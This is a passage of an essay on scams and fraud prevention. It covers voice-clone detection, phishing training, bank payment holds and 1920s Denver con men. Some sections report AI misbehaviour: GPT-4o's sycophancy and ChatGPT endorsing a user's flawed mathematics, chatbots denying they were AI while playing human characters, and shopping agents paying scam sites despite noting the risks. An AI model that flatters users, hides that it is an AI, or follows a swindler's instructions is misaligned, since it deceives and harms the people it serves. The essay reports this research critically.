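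Braucher and Orbach's work on con men defines scamming in a way that doesn't require a lie or a particular liar. In the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces, they call it "the exploitation of predictable imperfect decisions for profit facilitated by persuasion tricks". They list "institutional scammers" and the role of intent and knowledge among the difficulties, and raise the possibility of using industry standards. Intent is hard to find in an institution because one team may choose the reward signal, another may watch the usage figures, and nobody decides to deceive a customer.

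A company's knowledge is easier to establish. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update, but it had no release test for it. That looks more like carelessness than fraud. After withdrawing the update, the company knew that users' ratings could push a model towards flattery, that satisfied users didn't prove a model was safe, and that its existing tests could miss the problem. A firm that knows this and keeps a flattering model because people use it more is much closer to Braucher and Orbach's institutional scammer, even if none of its employees writes anything false. An industry standard could be based on whether the firm tested for sycophancy, looked separately at its most dependent users and acted on what it found.

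Intent still matters for blame, and it would be wrong to call OpenAI a swindler based on the GPT-4o episode. The records that the 42 states have demanded could change that judgement. Florida will be justified in calling the conduct "purposeful" if they show that the company measured how much flattery increased usage or subscriptions and kept it for that reason. OpenAI's account will look much stronger if the company repeatedly tried to remove the flattery even though usage fell as a result.

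## Can people or software learn to recognise the con?

The target of a con can judge only what the swindler shows them: the spelling of a message, a voice or a face, the story, and the way the relationship develops over weeks. AI has largely removed bad spelling as a warning sign, and it is removing odd voices and faces. It can also make the story more plausible, although the story still has to lead to a request for money. The way the relationship develops takes the longest to see, but it is the hardest sign to disguise because a con needs much the same steps whether a person or a model carries them out.

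### Spelling, voices and faces

Advice on scams still includes looking for mistakes in the writing. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, showed 214 younger and older adults 24 emails, half of them scams, and then another 24 after a short lesson. The warning signs in the lesson included misspellings, a wrong sender's address, urgency, and requests to click a link or give sensitive information. Some people only read the list, others also had to find the signs in three scam emails, and a control group had no lesson. Both kinds of lesson made people more inclined to call any email a scam, but no better at telling scams from honest emails.

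Suppose, with invented figures, that before the lesson someone flags eight of the twelve scams and two of the twelve honest emails, and afterwards flags ten scams and four honest emails. Catching two more scams may be worth wrongly flagging two more honest emails if they get many scams, but they have become more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice recordings were real or fake. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% caught by players of an earlier version in 2021. But they correctly identified only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. That is plausible, although some of the real recordings came from collections published since 2021 and may have been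 harder to judge.

The figure for fakes held steady, but the newer game included many older speech programs, and players caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which a swindler can easily buy. Practice helped slightly. Players averaged 67% in their first five rounds, and those who went past fifteen averaged 71%, but the game showed them the right answer each time.

Most everyday calls are genuine, so a listener with these error rates would raise many false alarms. If one call in a hundred used a fake voice, a listener as accurate as these players would wrongly suspect about 36 of the 99 genuine callers, and only about one suspicion in fifty would be right. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, about one in seven of its alarms would be right at the same rate of fake calls. Such software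 is also often less accurate on kinds of fake voice it wasn't trained on.

Copies of a particular person's voice are harder still to recognise. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports an experiment where hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. However, listeners in such experiments usually don't know the speaker, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a partner or close friend might be harder to fool. The target of a fake family emergency call has the advantage of knowing the real voice well, though a bad line and some crying would presumably reduce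 that advantage.

Müller and Choong cite a 2024 analysis of 56 studies in which people detected deepfakes of all kinds with 55.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 54% they manage when detecting lies. People were most accurate with voices, at 62%.

Recognising synthetic speech, even perfectly, would be a poor defence against fraud. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion to decide whether a caller was human. But the scripts for the people and the software contained the same "uh" and "um", and most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. All sixteen recordings were openings of scam calls, so a listener who recognised a human voice would have been no safer. People still carry out most romance-baiting, and many honest businesses use synthetic voices.

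Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI doesn't work either. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, then asked each one questions such as "Are you a bot?" None admitted to being an AI. The researchers suggest giving a suspected bot a counting or spatial puzzle that people find easy, but newer models may well solve it, and a swindler could always step in and answer it himself.

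### The story matters more than the lesson

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial in which UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees. Anyone who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. Over the whole trial, the click rate among trained staff was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group.

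The choice of email made a far bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for one about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but fell for the eighth.

More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the training sessions. People who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself helped, because people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such improvement. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference, as staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

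Training did even worse in an earlier company trial. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 employees in the trained half of the staff clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and Matetic conclude that phishing exploits a lack of attention rather than knowledge, even among the most susceptible employees. According to Ho and colleagues, staff in that study who received only a stern email about the consequences of clicking did as well as those who were trained. If so, training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

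These trials measured only clicks, but they do show how little a lesson helps when the story fits the reader's situation.

The request at the end of a con is harder to make plausible than the conversation leading up to it. Ma and colleagues describe a bank customer who paid a $500 electricity bill in gift cards because a caller had threatened to cut off his power. Fluent language doesn't make gift cards a normal way to pay for electricity. A person who knows a few firm rules, such as never paying a bill with gift cards, doesn't have to judge the caller's voice or manner.

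### Practising on weakened scams

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a trick and explains how it works, so they can resist the real one later. *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (Robb and Wendel, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of Americans. Participants spent about four and a half minutes judging six messages, three real and three fake, and after each one they learned the answer and what to look for. They became significantly better at detecting fraud without becoming less trusting of real messages. The training also protected them against fake Amazon emails, but training on emails didn't carry over to letters or text messages, and the benefit faded.

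Alberts and colleagues modelled their experiment on this work, but surprisingly their lesson didn't improve recognition. One likely reason is that their interactive group practised only on scams, while Robb and Wendel's participants also practised on real messages. Someone who sees only scams may just learn to answer "scam" every time. The Alberts experiment also had a small enough sample that it could have missed a modest improvement.

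*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), the largest of these trials, randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to a 15-minute game about scams, a set of awareness videos and tips, or an unrelated game. The scam game taught players about techniques such as false authority, urgency, and small requests that grow, because swindlers change their stories more often than their techniques. Its players became better at identifying scams than either of the other groups.

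At first they also distrusted some genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts. After 21 days that distrust had gone, but they were still better at spotting scams. The researchers planned to retest only the two groups that had some training, so the follow-up can't rule out that people simply got better at the test.

Other evidence suggests that training needn't put people off honest business. In the published version of *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) report no sign that lessons about fraud scared people away from investing altogether, which they had worried might happen. GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* describes a telephone training scheme whose users went on to save and borrow more through mobile money.

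None of these benefits seems to last long by itself. Ho and colleagues review studies in which the gains were gone after four or five months, and one in which they were gone after one month. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, short online lessons still protected people after three months, but only if they got a reminder. Romance-baiting scammers can spend months befriending a victim, so a lesson may wear off during the con it was meant to prevent.

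Most of these trials measured answers on a test, but Southwell and Proctor measured behaviour in *Calling all fraud fighters*. With the US Postal Inspection Service, they ran a randomised trial of mailed warnings with 2,253 past victims of mail fraud and tracked who responded to further scams over four months. The warnings reduced repeat victimisation compared with sending nothing, which is encouraging because reloaders and recovery swindlers look for past victims.

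Every trial here concerns a message, an offer or a short scenario, so none shows whether a person six weeks into a fraudulent online friendship would recognise the con.

### Why friendly talk passes the filter

In a review published by the FTC, a committee studying scam warnings calls software that works in the background, such as fraud-detection algorithms, critically important alongside education. AI companies already offer developers moderation tools that flag harmful content in messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these tools on 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each spanning seven days with 30 to 50 messages a day. The dialogues covered the first contact and the growing friendship but stopped before the financial fraud. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write them because, for ethical reasons, they couldn't send real victims' conversations to outside companies. Three human experts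 reviewed 40% of the dialogues.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which are short and full of threats, and 75.6% of scams in which a swindler pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back. But it correctly flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, and neither did OpenAI's Moderation API or Google's Perspective. Those two tools also missed all the tax scams, because their makers designed them mainly to catch abuse. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classified a message that included "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

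The tools let friendly talk through because the researchers ran them on one message at a time, and no single message was harmful. A new friend and a swindler may ask about someone's job in the same words, so making the tools more sensitive would only flag more real friends. In a conversation of 280 messages, a tool that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand would flag about a quarter of innocent friendships.

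The dialogues ended before anyone lost money, so the test doesn't show that the tools would miss a complete fraud. But if a compound's senior staff take over once the friendship is established, the friendship may be all that an AI company sees.

Gressel and colleagues propose judging the course of a whole conversation, for example by looking for rapid intimacy followed by a turn to finance. Software that did this would need to keep track of weeks of messages and avoid raising an alarm on thin evidence. It would also have to distinguish a swindler from a new partner who talks about money. Getting access to the messages may be the hardest part, because swindlers move promising targets early on to encrypted apps, where the platform can't read what they write. The software would therefore have to run on the target's phone or rely on whatever the target chose to share.

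Ma and colleagues have built a system that helps banks identify scams when they question customers about suspicious payments. It revises its judgement after each turn of the conversation, but waits while the bank and customer exchange greetings or confirm the customer's identity. On 1,115 real conversations, it picked the correct type of scam from six broad types 84.41% of the time. This is much easier than finding a swindler among thousands of ordinary friendships, because the bank is already suspicious and the customer is describing what happened.

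### Asking a chatbot

Anyone can now ask a chatbot whether a suspicious message or website is a scam. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how well this might work. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then had six models explore them and judge which were scams. The models identified 97% of the scam sites. They also wrongly flagged about 4% of the legitimate sites on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 9% depending on the model.

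Those error rates are low enough for the check to help someone who already has doubts about a site. If half of the sites that people ask about are scams, about 96% of the warnings will be right. The check would be much less useful if it ran on every page a person visits. If only one site in a hundred were a scam, about four warnings in five would be wrong.

The websites may have been easier to judge than real ones. Many fraudulent shops look normal until the goods fail to arrive, so Wu and colleagues made sure that every site showed some evidence of fraud before payment, which they had to add to about half of the sites.

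A relationship is also harder for a chatbot to check than a website, because the chatbot has only the user's account of it. Someone in love with a swindler will describe him kindly, and a sycophantic model may endorse that description, as ChatGPT endorsed Allan Brooks's mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether chatbots give sound advice to people in the middle of a romance-baiting fraud.

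The mark also has to think to ask, though asking a chatbot privately may be easier than admitting the whole story to a relative.

### When the agent is the mark

The same six models did much worse when Wu and colleagues gave them a task instead of a question. Each model acted as an agent that could click, type and pay on a website, and it received an ordinary request from a user, such as booking a rental. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as making the payment, and counted a scam as detected if the agent stopped and told the user that the site looked suspicious.

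| Model | Deceived during an errand | Detected during an errand | Recognised the scam when asked | Accused a legitimate site when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

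The agents resisted theft much better than they resisted cons. They went ahead with only 2% of the scams that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, but with 28% of those that involved a payment. The rate for fake investments was 34%.

Failure to recognise a scam doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly, they identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. In 220 of the 492 cases of deception, the agent mentioned a specific risk but still went ahead. One agent noted that it would have to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100, but paid it anyway. Another confirmed an investment that promised an 8,000% return.

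Agents that voiced a concern but still paid usually cited the user's request. Agents that stopped often said the same request didn't cover the website's terms. A swindler can exploit an instruction to finish the job in place of greed, which a model doesn't have.

Adding a one-sentence note that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying reduced deception by 24 percentage points across the three models tested. It also reduced the share of errands the agents completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling them that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. The hospital staff gained only 1.7 points from months of training, but an agent can get its reminder at the start of every errand, so it doesn't have to retain the lesson from one errand to the next.

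Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results don't show whether an agent is safer than its owner. Most of the models they tested were smaller, cheaper ones. In almost half of the detections, the agent stopped before the decisive evidence was on the screen, so some detections may reflect general wariness.

An agent can also lose money to a seller who is who they claim to be. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested software that monitors agents' payments for twenty kinds of fraud and abuse. It measured how often the software detected them, not how often agents fell for them. The software caught 90% of payments that exceeded the agent's limit, but did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds.

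The software caught only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% more than the quoted price, and it wrongly flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more of the overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases, because honest prices also change. The test used synthetic transactions based on real payment data, with only about 30 examples of each kind. Both authors work for Gordon AI, the company behind the software.

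The median payment in the data was 0.7 cents. If human review costs a dollar per payment, it costs about 143 times as much as the median payment. Most swindlers find small sums costly to collect, but a seller can overcharge thousands of agents by a fraction of a cent each because the payment system collects the money automatically. Human review becomes affordable for agents that spend dollars rather than fractions of a cent.

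The users in Wu and colleagues' experiment had no stake in the scam. But a mark who already believes in a fake investment might tell the agent to ignore warnings and send the money. If the agent treats its user's request as permission, it would then carry out the swindler's instructions with the mark's authority.

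## What can stop the payment once the victim believes the story?

A victim who trusts a swindler will order the payment, or tell an agent to, and will usually ignore warnings about the story. But the swindler also needs haste or secrecy, so that nobody interrupts the victim, and a way to collect the money. A defence can therefore work even if the victim still believes the lie, by delaying the payment, bringing in someone the swindler didn't choose, or checking who is asking for the money and who will receive it.

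Safeguards have to work before the money leaves, because it is difficult to get back. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

### Making the payment wait

In 1972 the FTC adopted a cooling-off rule for door-to-door sales. Buyers who agreed at home to purchase goods worth $25 or more had three business days to cancel, and the seller had to give them a cancellation form. With a salesman in the living room, people agree to things they would refuse the next morning, and the rule let them cancel without proving that he had lied.

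The rule works only against a seller who can be found and made to return the money. A swindler will keep it, so a delay meant to stop a con has to hold back the payment itself.

Until recently, British banks had little power to stop a payment. *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) explains that a bank could warn a customer but generally had to carry out a valid order. New regulations took effect on 30 October 2024. They let a bank delay a payment for up to a further 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* says the extra time will help banks investigate and "break the spell".

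Holding legitimate payments can harm customers. BBC's *Banks to put four-day hold on suspicious payments* reports that the Society of Licensed Conveyancers, whose members handle house purchases, feared a freeze could be catastrophic for buyers who have to move large sums quickly. Banks must tell customers about a delay, explain how to unblock the payment, and compensate them for any extra charges.

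Even an accurate filter would stop many honest payments. Britain's main instant-transfer system carries roughly five billion payments a year. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banking industry's own count, lists 519,433 payments that victims themselves made to swindlers in 2025, or about one for every 10,000 transfers. If banks held half of the fraudulent payments and one in a thousand honest ones (both rates are invented for illustration), they would stop about 260,000 frauds and five million honest payments. Only about one in twenty of the held payments would be fraudulent.

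Singapore has gone further with its Protection from Scams Act, which lets police order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) says the bill was aimed at victims who insist, despite the evidence, that they are not being scammed. Police consider whether the victim has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* says the orders are a last resort and last 30 days, with up to five renewals. It also describes a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

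Police have rarely used this power. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 orders by 15 February 2026, although police recorded 37,308 scam cases in 2025. Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police agreed. Police lifted one order because they judged the person was no longer at risk. Nine were still in force, and two had ended only because they reached the limit of five renewals. Police presumably kept renewing those two because they thought the victims would still pay, even after almost six months.

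Many marks in the big con went home to get their money and still came back with it days or weeks later. A three-day hold on a payment can ruin a story about an arrest this afternoon, but a swindler who has courted someone for months can explain the hold away as one more obstacle. How the bank uses the time therefore matters as much as the delay. Guidance from the regulator, the FCA's *FG24/6*, covers both when banks may delay a payment and how they should use the time.

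No published study seems to isolate the effect of these holds. Frontier Economics evaluated a duty to refund most victims, not the law on delays. But payment firms responded to that duty partly with more holds, closer monitoring, and specialist staff who talk to customers about risky payments. Monthly losses over the instant-transfer system were about 21% lower in the year after the duty began than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The firms with the worst fraud rates generally improved most. Every firm faced the duty at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics could not say how much of the fall any one measure caused.

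UK Finance reports that losses of this kind rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. This is compatible with the 21% fall that Frontier Economics found, because UK Finance dates a fraud by when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the payment was made. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics also counted only losses from frauds that victims reported within six months. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so UK Finance objects that the evaluation misses many romance and investment frauds. The 21% fall is decent evidence that banks can stop quick frauds, but it shows little about long ones.

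Swindlers also look for payments that nobody will delay. Between 2023 and 2025, British losses through international transfers from personal accounts rose from about £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics thinks tighter controls probably pushed some fraud into these channels but can't say how much. In Singapore, some swindlers have stopped using transfers altogether. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, which are harder to trace. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims also handed over cash, luxury watches, and bank cards with their PINs.

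### Someone the swindler didn't choose

Paul Webb kept his £59 by taking the Spanish prisoner's letters to the police. Talking to someone else works because that person hasn't spent weeks getting to like the swindler and has nothing to gain from the story being true. But that person must be outside the con. The Singapore Police Force describes investment chat groups where one scammer plays the mentor and others play satisfied members, much like the actors in the fake betting shop.

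When a victim withdraws cash, a bank cashier is often the last outsider who can stop the payment. Britain's Banking Protocol trains branch staff to recognise warning signs, question the customer and call the police, who come to the branch. According to MoneyAge's *Banking protocol stops £25m being lost to fraud*, the protocol began as a London pilot in October 2016 and reached all 45 British police forces by March 2018.

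In one case from April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. The cashier didn't need to know anything about gutters to see that something was wrong, and a member of staff called the police, who arrested two men.

The table compares figures from UK Finance with an early count in FF News' *Banking Protocol Prevents £25M in Fraud and Leads to 197 Arrests*. The last two rows, for 2025 and for the whole period, are calculated from the others.

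| | Early total, 2018 | 2025 alone | Whole period to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3,682 | 12,034 | over 81,000 |
| Arrests | 197 | 136 | 1,662 |
| Money stopped | £24.7 million | £58.8 million | £433 million |
| Money stopped per call | £6,720 | about £4,900 | about £5,300 |
| Arrests per 100 calls | 5.4 | 1.1 | about 2 |

All of these figures come from the industry that helps run the scheme. Counting a whole withdrawal as "stopped" assumes that the customer would have lost the money and didn't send it another way later. UK Finance doesn't report how many calls concerned legitimate withdrawals. The fall in arrests per call could mean more false alarms, or that fewer swindlers now wait outside. The Singapore Police Force credits interventions with victims for preventing at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, and that figure has the same weakness.

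The evidence is better for AARP's BankSafe, which trains bank staff to spot the exploitation of older customers. Unlike the Banking Protocol's figures, it comes from a trial with a comparison group. AARP reports that in the six-month trial, which Virginia Tech evaluated, trained staff saved sixteen times as much money as untrained staff. A ratio that large may depend on a few big withdrawals, and it doesn't show whether the customers stayed safe afterwards.

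Swindlers have adapted by telling victims what to say, such as that the cash is for building work or a car. A swindler posing as a detective may add that the cashier is a suspect. The victim then lies to the one person who could help, believing this is the responsible thing to do. This coaching has the same effect as the guilty secret in the wire, but it also works on honest people. Asking a coached customer what the money is for does little good. It is better to ask whether anyone has told them how to answer, because that describes what is happening to them.

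Someone who pays by phone doesn't meet a cashier, so some banks have specialists ring the customer. In long frauds, banks have several chances to intervene. According to UK Finance, British victims of romance fraud make 9.7 payments on average. But UK Finance's totals work out at only about £640 per payment, and the first ones are usually small, so few payments look unusual on their own.

A trusted contact is a person whom a customer names in advance for the bank or broker to call if something looks wrong. Since 2018, American brokers have had to make a reasonable effort to get a name. The contact can't trade or withdraw money. The main advantage is that the customer usually picks this person before the swindler turns up. But customers can decline to name anyone, and an older customer may name a relative who is exploiting them. Good evidence of how much money these contacts have saved is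 hard to find.

### Calling back

When Webb telegraphed the chaplain to check the prisoner's story, he used a contact the prisoner had supplied. A check like that only reaches another part of the con. Calling back works when the victim finds the number independently, for example on a bank card or in their own address book.

Even then, the victim's call or letter has to reach the right person. When Mary Sophia Vooght wrote to a magistrate in Murcia, the fake chaplain replied. British telephone swindlers later did something similar by staying on the line after the victim hung up, so that when the victim tried to call the bank, the swindlers answered. Telephone companies responded by cutting the time a line stayed open.

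Today a scammer may control a friend's messaging account, so a reply in the same chat reaches only the scammer. In the first half of 2026, the Singapore Police Force recorded 391 cases in which scammers used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money, often as an emergency loan. Victims typically discovered the fraud after paying, when they checked with the real owner. Checking through another channel before they paid would have protected them.

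A firm can also make it easier to check who is calling. Singapore's major banks now send a notification through their apps when they ring a customer, so if no notification arrives, a caller who claims to be from the bank is suspect. Many people find it rude to hang up on someone who may really be from the bank, and the notification lets them check without doing so.

Awkwardness may also have mattered in the Hong Kong video conference with the fake chief financial officer. Ashraf argues that interrupting to verify the participants would have seemed unprofessional. A firm can remove that problem by requiring a call-back for every large payment, so that checking doesn't imply the chief financial officer is a fake. Ashraf also predicts that as call-backs spread, swindlers will try to intercept them and answer in a cloned voice. Ashraf gives no data on this, but the fake chaplain is a good precedent.

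A family password does the same job within a single call. In 2024 the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. A swindler can clone a son's voice without knowing the word. But people forget passwords, particularly when frightened, and a swindler can claim that the son has forgotten it because of a head injury. There seems to be no published trial of family passwords, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

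Neither method does much against romance-baiting. Calling back exposes a scammer who is impersonating a real person or institution, because the victim reaches the real one. The supposed lover is invented, so a victim who calls reaches the person they have been writing to.

### Does the name match?

A payee check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the payment is sent. Britain's largest banking groups began introducing their version, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. According to Frontier Economics, those groups covered around 90% of the relevant transfers, and smaller firms joined in 2023 and 2024.

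The check is aimed at frauds that divert a payment from the person the victim means to pay. In a typical case, a house buyer gets new account details in a message that seems to come from their solicitor. In 2020, such frauds made up over half of British losses from payments that victims made themselves. By 2025, their share was just under a quarter, and the amount lost to them had fallen by at least a third, to about £139 million. UK Finance says only that payee checks and warnings may help to catch these frauds earlier, and it also credits wider investment in prevention and education. The timing suggests that the checks helped, but doesn't show how much.

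Losses rose, however, when the account did belong to the person or company the victim meant to pay. Frauds involving fake investments, romances, sales and advance fees cost £437 million in 2025, up 35% in a year. If someone believes a fraudulent investment company is honest, a message confirming the company's name can only reassure them.

The check is also unreliable if account holders can choose the name it shows. Singapore's PayNow transfer service let customers choose a nickname, and scammers used nicknames to pose as real people and organisations. Banks withdrew the feature for retail customers on 6 June 2026. If the name won't match, a swindler can warn the victim in advance and supply a reason, just as he would coach a victim on what to tell the cashier.

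### A call asking for bail

Suppose a mother answers the phone and hears a perfect clone of her son's voice, crying. The caller says he has hurt someone in a car accident, is under arrest, and needs $9,000 for bail by five o'clock. He begs her not to tell his father. A man who says he is the son's lawyer then takes over and explains how to pay, and she believes them both.

If she pays by bank transfer, an overnight hold would probably save the money, because her son is likely to ring or come home. But the bank needs a reason to suspect fraud, and it may not have one if the lawyer has told her to say the money is for a new boiler. If the lawyer sends a courier to collect cash, there is no transfer to hold, but a cashier could question her when she withdraws the money. Telling her husband would be quicker, because he could ask why their son's lawyer needs cash, or ring their son.

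The payee check is the weakest of the four here, because the lawyer can give her the receiving account holder's name and say that this is the bail agent. The name will match unless he has claimed that the money is going to a court or a well-known law firm.

Ringing her son on his own number is the best defence. If he answers from work, the con ends within a minute, without help from a bank. If the lawyer has said that the police took her son's phone, she can ring his flatmate, or look up the police station's number herself and call it. She could also have asked the caller for the family password.

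These checks work just as well when the voice is a perfect clone. The clone doesn't change where her son is or what he says when he picks up his own phone, and the cashier never heard the voice. Calling her son can fail if the swindler has also taken over his number, because the swindler could then answer in the cloned voice. In that case she would need to reach someone else or use the password.

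A better voice clone still does harm, because if it convinces three times as many parents, there will be about three times as many victims among those who don't check. Parents who have no doubts may also see no reason to ring back. Families therefore do better with a fixed rule, such as always ringing back before sending money, than with a plan to ring back if a call seems odd.

### When there is no payment to stop

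Most of these defences depend on a payment, so they can do little when a chatbot misleads a user who sends nobody any money. Allan Brooks did pay for a ChatGPT subscription, but a payee check would have passed it because OpenAI was the company he meant to pay. His bank would have had no reason to hold such an ordinary purchase. Calling back wouldn't have exposed an impostor either, because he really was talking to ChatGPT.

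Waiting a week before acting on a chatbot's advice helps a little, because the person may lose some enthusiasm or learn something new. But Brooks went on believing ChatGPT for weeks. Reminders to take a break at least interrupt the conversation.

Another person is the most useful of the four, because they can judge the idea without having been flattered for weeks. But nobody is placed to step in as a bank cashier can, because a person can develop a delusion in private for months, while a swindler has to send the mark through a bank or to a meeting with a courier. A chatbot company could let users name a trusted contact, as brokers do. But a false alarm would reveal a private conversation to a relative, which many people would mind more than a delayed transfer.

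The nearest equivalent to calling back is to check the claim instead of the speaker. Brooks could have taken his work to a mathematician, or given it to a different chatbot with no record of the earlier conversation. The chatbot would have been easier to consult but less reliable, because it might have flattered him too. It would probably have done better if he had asked it to find the mistake and hadn't said the work was his.

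Some harmful advice can't do damage until the user deals with someone else. A person who wants a dangerous drug may need a pharmacist, and one who plans to quit a job has to tell an employer. Intermediaries like these can ask questions as a cashier would, but few have been trained in what to ask.

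## Who else makes the con possible, and should they pay for it?

A bank cashier who has no part in a con can still stop it by asking the right question. The big-con gangs also depended on outsiders, above all the police who sold them protection. According to biblio-excerptise, the police sold it on the condition that the gang left local people alone. That suited officials, because a swindled tourist soon went home and couldn't vote in the next election.

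### How Denver lost its fixer

Lou Blonger arranged the fix in Denver for more than thirty years. *Fighting the Underworld* (Van Cise, 1936) describes how he befriended the police chief in the late 1880s and came to decide which criminals could work in the city. At one time he had a private telephone line to the chief's office, and the police arrested or released people on his orders. When one of his con men tried to swindle a Colorado deputy sheriff, Blonger took him by cab to the city limits and made him walk away along the railway.

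When Philip Van Cise, a lawyer, ran for district attorney in 1920, Blonger offered him $25,000 for a campaign that Van Cise expected to cost $2,000. Blonger then asked for bond to be set at $1,000 whenever he had to get a man out of jail. A suspect forfeits his bond if he doesn't appear for trial, so a gang that had taken $25,000 from a tourist could let the arrested man disappear and lose only 4% of its takings. When Van Cise suggested a bond of twice the sum stolen, Blonger lost interest in him.

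Van Cise won anyway, by working around the police. According to Westword's *Phil Van Cise*, the police chief told him that raids were useless because somebody would warn the targets. When tourists complained, detectives took them around the city but never found the fake stock exchange. Van Cise raised $15,000 from thirty wealthy citizens and hired investigators from outside the city. One took leave from the Federal Narcotics Bureau, according to Denver Public Library's *Photo Archive Friday*. The investigators watched Blonger's office from across the street and hid listening devices in it. Van Cise subpoenaed the gang's telegrams and call records, and a janitor brought him the contents of Blonger's wastebasket. He also kept one of Blonger's spies on his staff to feed the gang false news.

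On 24 August 1922, state police and armed volunteers made the arrests without any Denver police. By nightfall they were holding 33 men in the basement of Van Cise's church, because he didn't trust the city's jailers either. Somebody then tried to bribe the jury. A juror named Herman Okuly reported the $500 he was offered, and when three others held out for acquittal, he told them that he had given his money to the judge and they still had theirs. They changed their votes, and in March 1923 the jury convicted all twenty defendants.

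Len Reamey, a gang member who testified, said that the roper got about 40% of each theft, the inside man 15% and the clerk 5%. Blonger and his partner took nearly a third for "overhead". Reamey thought they kept 10% each and spent the rest on bribes, which would put bribes at more than a tenth of what the gang stole.

Attacking the protection worked better than arresting swindlers one at a time because ropers were much easier to replace than Blonger. Dozens of con men drifted into Denver every summer, but nobody else had spent three decades collecting favours from its officials. The method needed unusual luck, though, including an honest prosecutor, rich donors and Okuly. It also cleared the trade from only one city. Federal agents told Van Cise that the same gang worked in Florida and Cuba in the winter, and Maurer was still describing profitable big cons in 1940. Denver didn't get honest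 government either, and its next mayor appointed a member of the Ku Klux Klan as chief of police.

Van Cise is telling his own story, and Maurer consulted him while writing *The Big Con*, so their accounts are less independent than they look. But the arrests and verdicts don't depend on either man's memory.

### Enablers who take no bribes

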